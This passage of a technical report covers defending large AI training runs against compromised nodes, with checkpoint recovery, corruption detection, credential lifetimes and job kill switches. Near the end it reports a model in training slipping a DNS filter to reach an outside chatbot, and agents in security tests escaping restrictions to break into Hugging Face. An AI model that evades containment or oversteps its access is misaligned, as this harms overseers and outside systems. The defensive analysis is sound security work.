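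In five days, the job takes 21,600 steps and writes 240 checkpoints, and all 20 copies of the model change in the same way. Recovery from peers' memory therefore copies the tampered weights to the spare. Dynamic replay, another quick method that Guo and Tomlinson describe, has the surviving nodes recompute only the part of a step that a failed node lost, and it also builds on the current weights. After replacing the node, the operator still has to decide whether to keep what the job has learned since the break-in.

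### Choosing the restart point

The safest choice is the last checkpoint saved before the compromise. The alarm gives only the latest possible time of the break-in, so the operator has to look for the earliest possible time. Switch traffic counts and the issuer's records are better evidence than the node's own logs. If the operator reboots nodes in rotation, the node's last good boot check also limits how early the break-in could have happened, unless the attacker hid somewhere the check doesn't measure.

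Suppose a node fails a file check on day 15, and the switch counts show that it first contacted an unusual address on day 10. Restarting from day 10 means repeating 120 hours of training, which costs $3.84 million, a sixth of the price of the run. If an attacker got in at the end of day 3 and nobody noticed until day 30, repeating the work would cost $20.7 million, or 90 percent of the price.

The evidence rarely shows exactly when the attacker got in. Restarting from a checkpoint two days earlier costs another $1.54 million. If there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker got in during those two days, the earlier restart is worth the money when using a tampered model would do more than $15.4 million of harm. A lab that plans to release the model to millions of people could easily estimate more harm than that. For a research model that nobody will deploy, the later checkpoint is probably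 good enough.

Before restarting, the operator has to fix the weakness the attacker used and should also check the training data, because the repeated steps will read any poisoned files again.

Operators can choose among old checkpoints only if they have kept them. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, a checkpoint takes up about 4.9 terabytes if the weights and the optimizer's two running averages use four bytes per value. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping all 1,440 checkpoints would cost about $70,000 over the run, and keeping one every six hours would cost about $5,800. After a break-in, the wider spacing adds nearly three hours of repeated work on average, which costs $88,000. If one run in ten has a break-in, that averages $8,800 per run, much less than the $64,000 saved on storage. Keeping only the last few checkpoints saves a little more money, but the operator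 may have to start the whole run over.

### What faulty chips show about testing the weights

Since restarting costs so much, an operator may prefer to test the weights and keep them if they pass. The best evidence on what such tests can detect comes from studies of silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Like a compromised node, the chip feeds wrong numbers into a job that looks healthy. Faulty chips are easier to study than compromised nodes because researchers can run the same work on a good chip and compare the results.

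These faults are fairly common. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents from 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. Most of the incidents didn't trigger the training framework's alarms. At ByteDance's incident rate, the reference run would have about six. In Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions to numerical errors of this kind. Engineers traced them to seven hosts in investigations that took from several hours to several days.

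In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on a healthy node and on each of 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. The training loss, a measure of the model's error, was nearly identical on all the nodes, but the weights drifted apart. The faults changed the gradients by at most 5.1 percent in a single step.

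In tests that fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, the loss on a faulty node jumped near the end of training on one task, and the resulting model had 0 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent on the healthy node. On two other tasks, the same node gave normal results. Comparing a model's answers with those of a healthy model doesn't help much either. On a mathematics task, models from faulty nodes disagreed with the healthy one on up to 42 percent of the questions, but changing only the random seed on healthy hardware produced 57 percent disagreement.

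Much larger changes can also be hard to see in the loss. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed 10 percent of the values in a model's tensors (arrays of numbers) by 1 or 10 percent during training. The loss initially differed by less than 5 percent from that of an unmodified run, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

Further clean training doesn't reliably repair the damage. In *TrainSDC* (2026), Xia, Xu and colleagues flipped bits at different points in two small language models. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much attention each word gets, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest lasting change. Errors in most other parts of the forward calculation caused bigger jumps in the loss that faded. Unlike a faulty chip, which hits these places by chance, an attacker can choose them.

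An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is a four-word sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take around 200,000 years. Testers can search more efficiently than trying every sequence, but a model that passes every ordinary test may still contain a backdoor.

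After random faults, a lab can often reasonably keep weights that pass ordinary tests, since most of Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned models performed about as well as those from the healthy node. After a break-in, the decision should depend on what the attacker could reach. An attacker with only a read-only storage token couldn't have changed the weights. If the attacker had root access to a training node, tests can't rule out deliberate tampering, and a lab that intends to deploy the model should restart from an earlier checkpoint.

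It can be hard to tell a faulty chip from an attack. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic stress tests missed more than 60 percent of defective GPUs, so passing one doesn't rule out a fault. Guo and Tomlinson cite research on attacks that corrupt models by disturbing a GPU's memory, which could look like a hardware fault. The operator can install clean software on the removed node and replay the steps that went wrong. If the errors return, the chip is the likely cause, though some chips fail so rarely that the operator may have to replay the steps many times.

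### Signed records of each checkpoint

Guo and Tomlinson ask operators to keep chain-of-custody records that follow data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. For checkpoints, a service outside the job can write a signed record each time the job saves one. The record would contain:

- a hash of every file, and of the previous record
- the step number, the position in the training data and the random seeds
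- the nodes that have taken part since the last checkpoint, with their latest attestation results

The hashes show whether a file has changed since the service signed the record. The service will also sign a checkpoint that was tampered with beforehand, so a matching hash doesn't prove that the weights were right when it signed. Having two groups hash the same part of the model offers some protection. Their copies should be identical, so a mismatch reveals that a node saved something other than the weights in use.

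The operator can use the list of nodes to choose a restart point. If a spare node joined the job on day 9 and is found on day 15 to be compromised, no checkpoint from before day 9 contains its gradients. Unless the attacker was also on other nodes, the operator has to repeat at most six days of work, or $4.6 million.

The record can also mark a checkpoint as doubtful. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person approve a model before it goes into production, and that person should see the mark.

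### Recomputing selected steps

Recomputation can detect tampering that leaves the loss unchanged. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a shadow replica, an extra copy of the model on its own machines. At each step, it repeats one group's work on the same data and compares the gradients. In the reference run, this adds 100 nodes and costs $1.15 million, or 5 percent of the run's price.

If the shadow picks one of the 20 groups at random at each step, its chance of catching an attacker who tampers with k steps is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. That is 5 percent for one step and 95 percent for 59 steps, which take about 20 minutes. To work against an attacker, the shadow has to read its data directly from storage, and its choice must stay hidden from the group until the group has sent its gradients. Ma and colleagues proposed the method for faulty chips and didn't test it.

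An operator can also check for tampering after the break-in by recomputing parts of the run. The operator loads a checkpoint, repeats the next half hour of training on clean machines and compares the result with the following checkpoint. In the five-day example, the job saved 240 checkpoints, one every half hour, and replaying 24 randomly chosen half hours costs $384,000. The chance of finding at least one tampered checkpoint is about 93 percent if the attacker tampered with 24 of the 240, but 10 percent if they tampered with only one.

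A half hour of training that replays correctly may still have started from tampered weights, so a match on day 14 doesn't show that days 10 to 13 were untampered. To be certain, the operator would have to replay every half-hour segment from day 10 onward, which takes as much compute as restarting from day 10. Replaying a sample is therefore better for confirming suspected tampering than for ruling it out. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack either, because the reference run would have about six hardware faults that could also cause one.

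### Why recomputation needs deterministic arithmetic

Recomputation works best when a repeated step gives exactly the same bits. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs add numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run.

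Zheng and colleagues identify other sources of variation. A failed network adapter can change the route by which the ranks sum their gradients, and therefore the order of addition. Repeating the work on a smaller cluster also changes the result, because the framework uses different methods. In their test, moving between 64 and 128 GPUs altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

If results vary between identical runs, the operator has to accept small differences, and an attacker can hide changes of the same size. ByteDance avoids this by making training deterministic. Its engineers fixed the random seeds and the order of communication, and rewrote some GPU routines. Step times changed by less than 0.01 percent, worth about $2,300 in the reference run, and debugging took 70 percent less time.

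The operator has to make the run deterministic before launch, because otherwise nobody can replay its steps exactly. With per-step fault tolerance, the job may sum gradients from 19 groups at one step and 20 at the next, so the checkpoint's record also has to list which groups contributed to each step.

### Checking nodes while the run continues

Several methods for detecting faulty chips check each calculation as it happens. For a matrix product AB, Lei and colleagues' detector compares (AB)1 with A(B1), where 1 is a column of ones. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the detector repeats the suspicious part of the calculation during an idle moment. The overhead was 0.86 percent on about 10,000 GPUs, which comes to $198,000 in the reference run.

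Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for harmful weight updates and recompute the latest step when they find one. They tested this on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues calculate the queries and keys twice and compare ranks to find other errors, which adds 1.65 to 6.76 percent overhead. At their chosen settings, the comparison between ranks caught 67 to 85 percent of large faults and 15 to 35 percent of small ones.

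Like other monitoring on the node, these checks fail against an attacker with root access, so other machines have to do the checking.

Robust aggregation replaces the plain sum of gradients with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Krum picks the gradient closest to its neighbors, and Bulyan repeats this kind of selection and then averages the middle values. In its simplest form, Krum would use the gradient from only one of the reference run's 20 groups at each step. The standard collective operation returns only the sum, so the operator would need different software to compare individual gradients.

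*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) is designed for jobs in which strangers train one model together over the internet. Each worker handles a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next stage. Robust aggregation doesn't cover this traffic, so *SENTINEL* places trusted verifier nodes between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of what workers normally send and compares every new message with it in four ways. It bans a worker after five violations, or at once if the deviation is 100 times the limit.

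The method was tested mostly on a model with 600 million parameters trained by 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. In the main test, it caught nearly all the workers that falsified forward results, often within seven steps. It caught none of those that flipped the signs of the gradients passed between stages, and the final loss rose from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. Noise designed to look normal in those gradients took 100 to 230 steps to detect, and about a quarter of the attackers using it escaped. In a test with 4 billion parameters and several kinds of forward attack, the method caught 69 percent of the attackers.

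Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too small to detect also do little harm, and they prove a limit on how far such attacks can move the final solution. The argument is convincing for sabotage, which they set out to stop. A backdoor can do its damage without raising the loss, so the argument doesn't cover backdoors, which they leave out of scope.

The method also assumes that most workers at each stage are honest and that there are no attackers in the first 1,000 steps. Both assumptions suit a data center with one compromised node better than the open internet. However, the software that Dolatabadi and colleagues built on already sends all traffic through coordinating nodes, whereas ranks in a data center exchange data directly by RDMA. Sending the data center's traffic through verifiers would probably slow the job considerably.

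| Method | Published evidence | Cost in the reference run | What an attacker on one node can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed checkpoint records | None for training jobs | Small | Tamper before the service signs |
| Shadow replica (Ma and colleagues) | Proposed, not tested | $1.15 million | Tamper with a few steps |
| Replaying 24 of 240 half hours | None for attacks | $384,000 | Tamper with a few half hours |
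| Checks on the GPU (Lei and colleagues) | 18 faults found in 35 million GPU-hours | $198,000 | Switch the checks off |
| Verifiers between stages (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | From 0 to 100 percent of attackers caught, depending on the attack | Unknown | Make small changes to gradients |
| Doing all the work twice | Every attack caught, at half the speed | $23 million | Little, if the second copy is clean |

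For an important model, deterministic training and signed records look like the best choices, because they add little overhead and make every later investigation easier. The shadow replica is worth considering if the operator fears tampering that lasts longer than a few minutes.

### Who may write, read and delete checkpoints

An operator can return to a clean checkpoint only if the attacker hasn't deleted or replaced it. Many jobs use one storage identity for everything, so a compromised node can do both. Separate identities limit the damage:

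- Training nodes get the write-only token described earlier, without permission to delete.
- A second identity can read them. The operator enables it only during restarts. At 4.6 restarts a day of ten minutes each, that is about 46 minutes a day.
- A third identity, outside the cluster, deletes checkpoints that the operator no longer needs.

Permission to write often includes permission to overwrite, so the operator also needs write-once storage, which prevents files from being changed or deleted until a set date. AWS calls its version Object Lock, and in its strictest mode not even the account owner can remove the lock early. A node can still upload a new version under the same name, so the signed record should identify the exact version, and a restart should load that one. The lock should last longer than a break-in could plausibly go unnoticed, which for the reference run means at least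 the 30 days of training.

### Copies that revocation can't recall

Restarting from a clean checkpoint restores the model's integrity, but it can't make a stolen copy secret again. Revoking the attacker's credentials only stops further downloads. Re-encrypting the stored files with a new key protects only later reads, and the attacker may not need a key, because storage services usually decrypt files for any authorized reader. The storage access log is the most useful evidence because it shows which checkpoints each identity read, and so whether the attacker has a model from day 5 or a nearly finished one.

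Presigned links can keep access open after a revocation. A presigned link is a signed web address that lets anyone who has it download or upload a particular file until it expires. On AWS, the storage service checks the permissions of whoever signed the link, so denying a node's session also blocks the links that the node signed. But some operators keep storage credentials off the nodes by having a central service sign the links. Revoking a node's session doesn't affect those links, which can last up to seven days on AWS, so an attacker who collected them earlier can still use them from any machine. Each node's share of a 4.9-terabyte checkpoint is about 2.4 gigabytes, which takes seconds to transfer, so links that last a few minutes are usually enough.

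Checkpoints sometimes contain credentials. Training scripts often save their settings with the weights, and those settings may include a token for a data source or an experiment tracker. Anyone who copies the checkpoint then has the token. The operator can't delete a file from write-once storage, so the only remedy there is to revoke the token. Saving a fixed list of settings is better than saving everything in the program's environment.

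Loading a checkpoint can also be dangerous, because many checkpoints use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens the file. A compromised node could plant malicious code in a checkpoint and infect the machine on which the operator tests it. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has blocked most such content by default, but older code and some training scripts turn this protection off. The operator should open suspect checkpoints only on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

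## What operators give up to keep a run going

Operators often skip the checks described so far because they fear a check will stop a run that costs $32,000 an hour. Official guidance for supercomputers largely supports this choice.

### What NIST accepts on supercomputers

*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft that adapts NIST's general list of security controls to supercomputers. It covers 288 controls and gives special advice on 60 of them. The final version (NIST, 2026), published on May 4, 2026, also adapts 60 controls. The advice described here comes from the draft, so an operator who has to comply should check it against the final text.

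Ordinary offices tend to require people to re-authenticate at a set interval. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *IA-11 Re-Authentication* limits a browser session to five days, so a person there would log in about six times during the reference run. Guo and colleagues write that on supercomputers the time to re-authenticate is "often set to infinity", because many connections inside the system are long-lived and re-authentication on the compute nodes will disrupt jobs. To reduce the risk, they suggest a screen lock, which protects a person's open session but does nothing about a process on a compute node.

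They also advise against automatically ending sessions with running jobs. A user can look inactive while one node waits for another to finish, and logging that user out could leave the job hanging.

This reasoning is sound for login sessions but goes too far for training jobs. In the same draft, Guo and colleagues distinguish a login session from the processes it started, and recommend tools such as tmux, which keep a program running after its user disconnects. An operator can therefore require the user to log in again without stopping the job. Storage credentials can also change during a run, so re-authentication disrupts jobs mainly when it involves the fabric.

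Other advice in the draft reduces what an operator would notice on a compute node:

- Private networks that outsiders can't reach may replace encryption inside the system, because encrypting that traffic "may not be practical at this time".
- After a user has logged in with several factors, connections between nodes under the same identity may do without them.
- Users with initial access to the system need no further authorization to reach their files.
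- Logs from the compute nodes and storage get the lowest priority.
- Integrity checks cover the system's own software but not the programs that users install, which would usually include the training code.
- Where nodes are identical, scanning one of them for known flaws may be enough.

Each of these is defensible for a research machine. For example, scanning one node finds a flaw that all 2,000 share but misses an intruder on any of the others. An operator who adopted the whole list could follow the draft and still have no check that would catch a compromised node before the job ends.

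In their draft, Guo and colleagues build on NIST's moderate set of controls and note that research supercomputers may tolerate longer outages than business systems. HPCwire's *Top HPC Players Creating New Security Architecture Amid Neglect* (2023) reported the view that availability and computing power matter at least as much as security on these shared machines.

### What changes in an AI data center

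Guo and Tomlinson ask for continuous authentication in AI data centers but give no interval. They acknowledge that these data centers lack established security standards of their own, and they plan to build future guidelines on the supercomputer overlay. An operator who reads both drafts can therefore find support both for never re-authenticating a running job and for re-authenticating it continuously.

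They also argue that zero trust prevents an attacker who has compromised one component from stealing the model. That is too optimistic for a training node, because if all the nodes share one storage identity that can read checkpoints, an attacker who compromises one node can copy the whole model.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used security standards with the needs of single-owner data centers that train frontier models. It concludes that those standards were not designed for AI training, and that accelerator fabrics have no points where an operator could inspect traffic or enforce a rule. Operators either treat the cluster like an ordinary data center or improvise their own controls. The report also notes that the value of lost compute time complicates decisions about containing an attack.

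The think tank recommends starting from NIST's high-impact controls, which are stricter than the moderate set, and documenting where a training cluster needs a substitute. This seems better for a valuable model because the operator has to justify each exception.

### Four common concessions

Some operators give a job credentials that last as long as the run. These don't need renewal, so an outage at the issuer can't interrupt the job. But if a thief copies a 30-day credential at a random moment, it has 15 days left on average. Cloud sessions don't last for weeks, so the operator usually has to store a permanent key, which still works after the job ends. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems* (January 2026) reports on another NIST draft, which treats weak protection, validation and revocation of tokens as a serious risk.

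Long-lived credentials can also expire while still in use because people forget about them. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for customers of the British operator O2 for most of a day. A 30-day training job that starts two days after its 30-day credential is issued would lose access to its storage two days before the end.

An operator can reduce the risk from a stolen key by accepting it only from the cluster's addresses, allowing it only to write checkpoints, and deleting it when the job ends. The address rule does not stop an attacker working from one of the cluster's nodes.

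Over the reference run, leaving the fabric without re-checks saves only about $4,000 compared with the schedule of restarts and checkpoints worked out earlier. Operators mainly save engineering work. The usual substitute, a private network, keeps outsiders away from the queue pairs but does nothing about a compromised member. Fencing a node within seconds is a better substitute, provided something detects the compromise.

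Operators also have to decide what a job does when the issuer is down. A job that fails open carries on without the check, so the operator may be unable to withdraw an identity during the outage, which gives an attacker a reason to cause one. A job that fails closed stops until the issuer returns, so an attacker can halt the run by causing an outage.

As a compromise, the current ranks can keep training while the job admits no new nodes and reads no checkpoints. This works until a machine breaks and needs a replacement. In the reference run, the chance of that happening during a one-hour outage is about one in six. If the outage lasts longer than a set limit, a person should decide whether to continue.

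Finally, operators postpone patches and key rotation. Guo and colleagues note that long-running jobs may outlast an organization's patching deadline, and say only that this needs special handling. They also consider a full-scale test system impractical, so an operator can't fully rule out that a patch will break the run.

Delaying a patch has become riskier. Guo and Tomlinson cite measurements showing that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known exploitation has fallen sharply since 2018. An operator who postpones a patch until the end of the reference run could leave a known flaw open for almost 30 days.

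Most key changes can wait for the next hardware failure, usually a few hours away. Operators can install patches that need a reboot through the standby rotation described earlier, which takes about a week. New accelerator drivers and math libraries should wait for a full stop, because nodes with different versions may compute slightly different results. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, operators can stop the run for an hour to patch every node, at a cost of $32,000. Closing the login nodes before the stop helps against flaws that need a local account, like the one in MUNGE.

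### A model of credential lifetime

A longer credential lifetime T lets the job survive a longer outage at the issuer, but it also gives a thief more time to use a stolen credential. If each node renews its storage credential halfway through its lifetime, as SPIRE does, the job is certain to survive only an outage of up to T/2, and a thief who copies a credential at a random moment has 0.75T left on average.

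Let p be the chance that a thief copies a credential during the run, and h the harm per hour of access. Let n be the expected number of outages in 30 days and m their average length in hours. If outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, the share that outlast the margin is e^(−T/2m). Assume that each of these stops the job for the rest of the outage, m hours on average, plus half an hour of lost work and restarting. The expected loss in dollars is

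p × h × 0.75T + n × e^(−T/2m) × (m + 0.5) × 32,000.

Published uptime figures give a rough idea of n. In November 2026, OpenAI's status page showed 99.93 percent uptime for ChatGPT's login and 99.98 percent for its API login, but OpenAI doesn't state the period these figures cover. Over 30 days, those rates would mean about 30 and 9 minutes of downtime. A customer login depends on similar systems to an issuer inside a cluster, though the two are not the same.

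Uptime figures don't show how long a single outage lasts. Microsoft's identity system was down for about three hours in September 2020, and Google's for about 47 minutes that December. In March 2021, an automated process at Microsoft removed a signing key that was still in use, and some services took about 14 hours to recover. A job using one-hour credentials, which have a 30-minute margin, would have been at risk in all three cases. With 12-hour credentials, which have a six-hour margin, it would have failed only in the longest outage.

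For this comparison, we assume an average of 0.5 outages per run, each lasting one hour on average, which matches the 30 minutes of downtime. We also assume that a thief copies a credential in one run out of ten. With one-hour credentials, 61 percent of outages outlast the margin, and the expected loss from outages is $14,600. With 12-hour credentials, the expected loss from outages is about $60.

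The loss from theft depends on what the thief does, so the table uses four assumptions. It values a stolen model at $23 million, the price of the run.

| Assumption about the thief | Expected loss, 1-hour credential | Expected loss, 12-hour credential | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does $10,000 of harm per hour | $15,300 | $9,100 | 12 hours |
| Does $100,000 of harm per hour | $22,100 | $90,100 | 1 hour |
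| Copies the whole model at once | $2.31 million | $2.30 million | 12 hours, barely |
| Finds the credential in a log, 6 hours later on average, then copies the model | $284,000 | $1.77 million | 1 hour |

If harm grows steadily with time, the one-hour and 12-hour lifetimes cost the same when the harm is about $17,600 an hour. If the thief can use a fresh credential immediately, the lifetime hardly matters, because copying the model takes minutes. The last row differs because only 12 percent of one-hour credentials still work by the time the thief finds them, compared with 77 percent of 12-hour ones.

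The assumption about average outage length matters much less. With 30 minutes of downtime per run, 12-hour credentials save about $3,200 if the average outage lasts 10 minutes and $9,600 if it lasts six hours. The saving never exceeds about $15,000, whatever the average length. Those credentials would save even less for a job that keeps training and retries the failed write, because an outage then costs money only if a machine breaks before the issuer is back up.

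The case for a one-hour token lifetime therefore depends mainly on how soon a thief uses the credential. Tokens that leak into log files or saved settings tend to be old when someone finds them, which is a good reason to choose one hour. But a thief who reads a token straight from a node's memory can use it before it expires, so the operator needs other protection, such as write-only permissions.

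Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic, which Guo and Tomlinson mention for high-security AI data centers, also helps. At 100 megabits per second, copying the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 405B would take 18 hours, so a thief outside the cluster could download at most 45 gigabytes with a one-hour token and 540 with a 12-hour one. But an attacker who first copies the model to another machine inside the cluster can keep sending it out after the token expires.

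The model covers only stolen credentials, because a compromised node can keep renewing its own.

### What security bodies and laboratories publish

The most common security standard for AI laboratories comes from RAND, a US research organization. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels. According to a summary with the same title by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, RAND's report identifies 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which kinds of attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, could carry out each one.

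*Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, summarizes the scale. Level 1 withstands amateurs, level 3 withstands criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 is for a laboratory that is a state's priority target. The speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 or solidly reaching level 3, and stressed that none of this is public.

In a later report on protecting algorithmic insights, RAND notes that the measures at its lower levels are close to industry best practices that most frontier developers might already follow. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for the highest level, which assume attackers with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known but still aim to preserve productivity.

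A criminal group is likely to use a stolen token or a known flaw, so short token lifetimes and quick patches help a lot. A state that uses an unknown flaw may get onto a node without leaving a trace the operator can recognize, so the operator can't rely on detection and has to limit in advance what each node can read and send. If the speaker's estimate is right, most laboratories can't assume they would keep a determined state off all 2,000 nodes for a month.

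### Stopping the whole job

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service, introduced on November 9, 2026, that tracks research jobs and can stop a whole job at once, halting its model output within 35 seconds of the decision.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI stops a running job. Each job gets an ID when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the program that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system marks its ID as terminated, and the engines reject all later requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because the engines briefly cache Control Room's answers. OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers often change the code of individual jobs.

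Control Room's check is close to the per-request access decision in NIST's definition of zero trust, but it checks the job, not the machine. It also fails closed, so all requests stop if Control Room is down. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI evidently prefers an interruption to running its strongest models without the check.

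Control Room protects against misbehaving models but would do little against an intruder in the reference run. It works for reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own output. A job that trains only on stored text doesn't use an inference engine, so Control Room wouldn't stop it. Even in the jobs it covers, the underlying process may continue without model output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. An attacker who controls the machine running the engine could also skip Control Room's check.

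An operator could use a similar design for ordinary training. Each node would check with a central service every 35 seconds whether the job may continue, or about 57 requests a second for 2,000 nodes. A compromised node could ignore a refusal, but the healthy ranks would stop, and training would end within about two steps because no collective operation can finish without them. The attacker would still be on the compromised node, so the operator would also have to fence the node.

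Deciding whether to stop a run can take far longer than 35 seconds. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes an incident in September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room. A model in training used a gap in the filtering of internet name lookups to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The automatic stop that staff expected didn't happen, and they were confused about whether to end the run. Someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later.

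Cutting the last step to 35 seconds makes little difference to a delay like that. The operator also has to decide beforehand which alerts stop a run automatically and who may stop it in other cases. OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alarms have stopped a job, according to CIOL, so other operators can't yet judge how much such a rule would disrupt their runs.

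### Isolation or checks on every node

Operators have a practical reason to rely on isolation, since they can't secure all the software that runs on a research cluster. *Enhanced User Separation* (2024), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing center (LLSC), notes that some users there run early "version 0" code that has bugs and no security built in yet. Controlling the network around such code is more realistic than rewriting it. A cluster with one job and a handful of authorized users also gives outsiders few ways in. OpenAI resumed its frontier training on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider.

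Isolation doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside. CIOL reports that in July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's security tests got around their restrictions by exploiting weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among the insiders that a data center has to guard against. Insiders also include administrators, and a malicious package in the container image puts an outsider in the same position. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes, which isolate a model by limiting what it can reach, alongside alignment work, monitoring and safeguards that block harmful actions.

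Checking every node also creates a security risk, because it requires issuers, verifiers and agents with wide powers, and a system that can evict any node is a valuable target. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management systems can spread across a whole cluster.

Compute costs don't settle the argument, because the stricter choices are cheap in the reference run:

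| Stricter choice | Approximate cost over 30 days |
|---|---|
| One-hour instead of 12-hour credentials | Up to $15,000 |
| Re-authenticating the fabric at restarts, or after 12 hours without one | $4,000 |
| Pausing whenever the issuer is down, at 30 minutes of downtime | $16,000 |
| One stop of an hour to patch every node | $32,000 |

Together the checks cost at most $67,000, or 0.3 percent of the run's cost. These figures exclude engineers' time, which could easily cost more, and the risk that a faulty check stops a healthy job. Both are better reasons to skip a check than the cost of the accelerators. An operator who trains large models all year can spread the engineering cost over many runs, so the case for skipping checks is strongest for a laboratory that trains only one model.

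Short-lived storage tokens that can be denied node by node are probably the best place for most operators to start, because the software already exists and a mistake affects only checkpoints. Fabric re-authentication can come later, once the operator has rehearsed it on small jobs. In the meantime, each skipped check should have a named owner and an end date, such as the next full restart, so that an exception made for one run doesn't become permanent.
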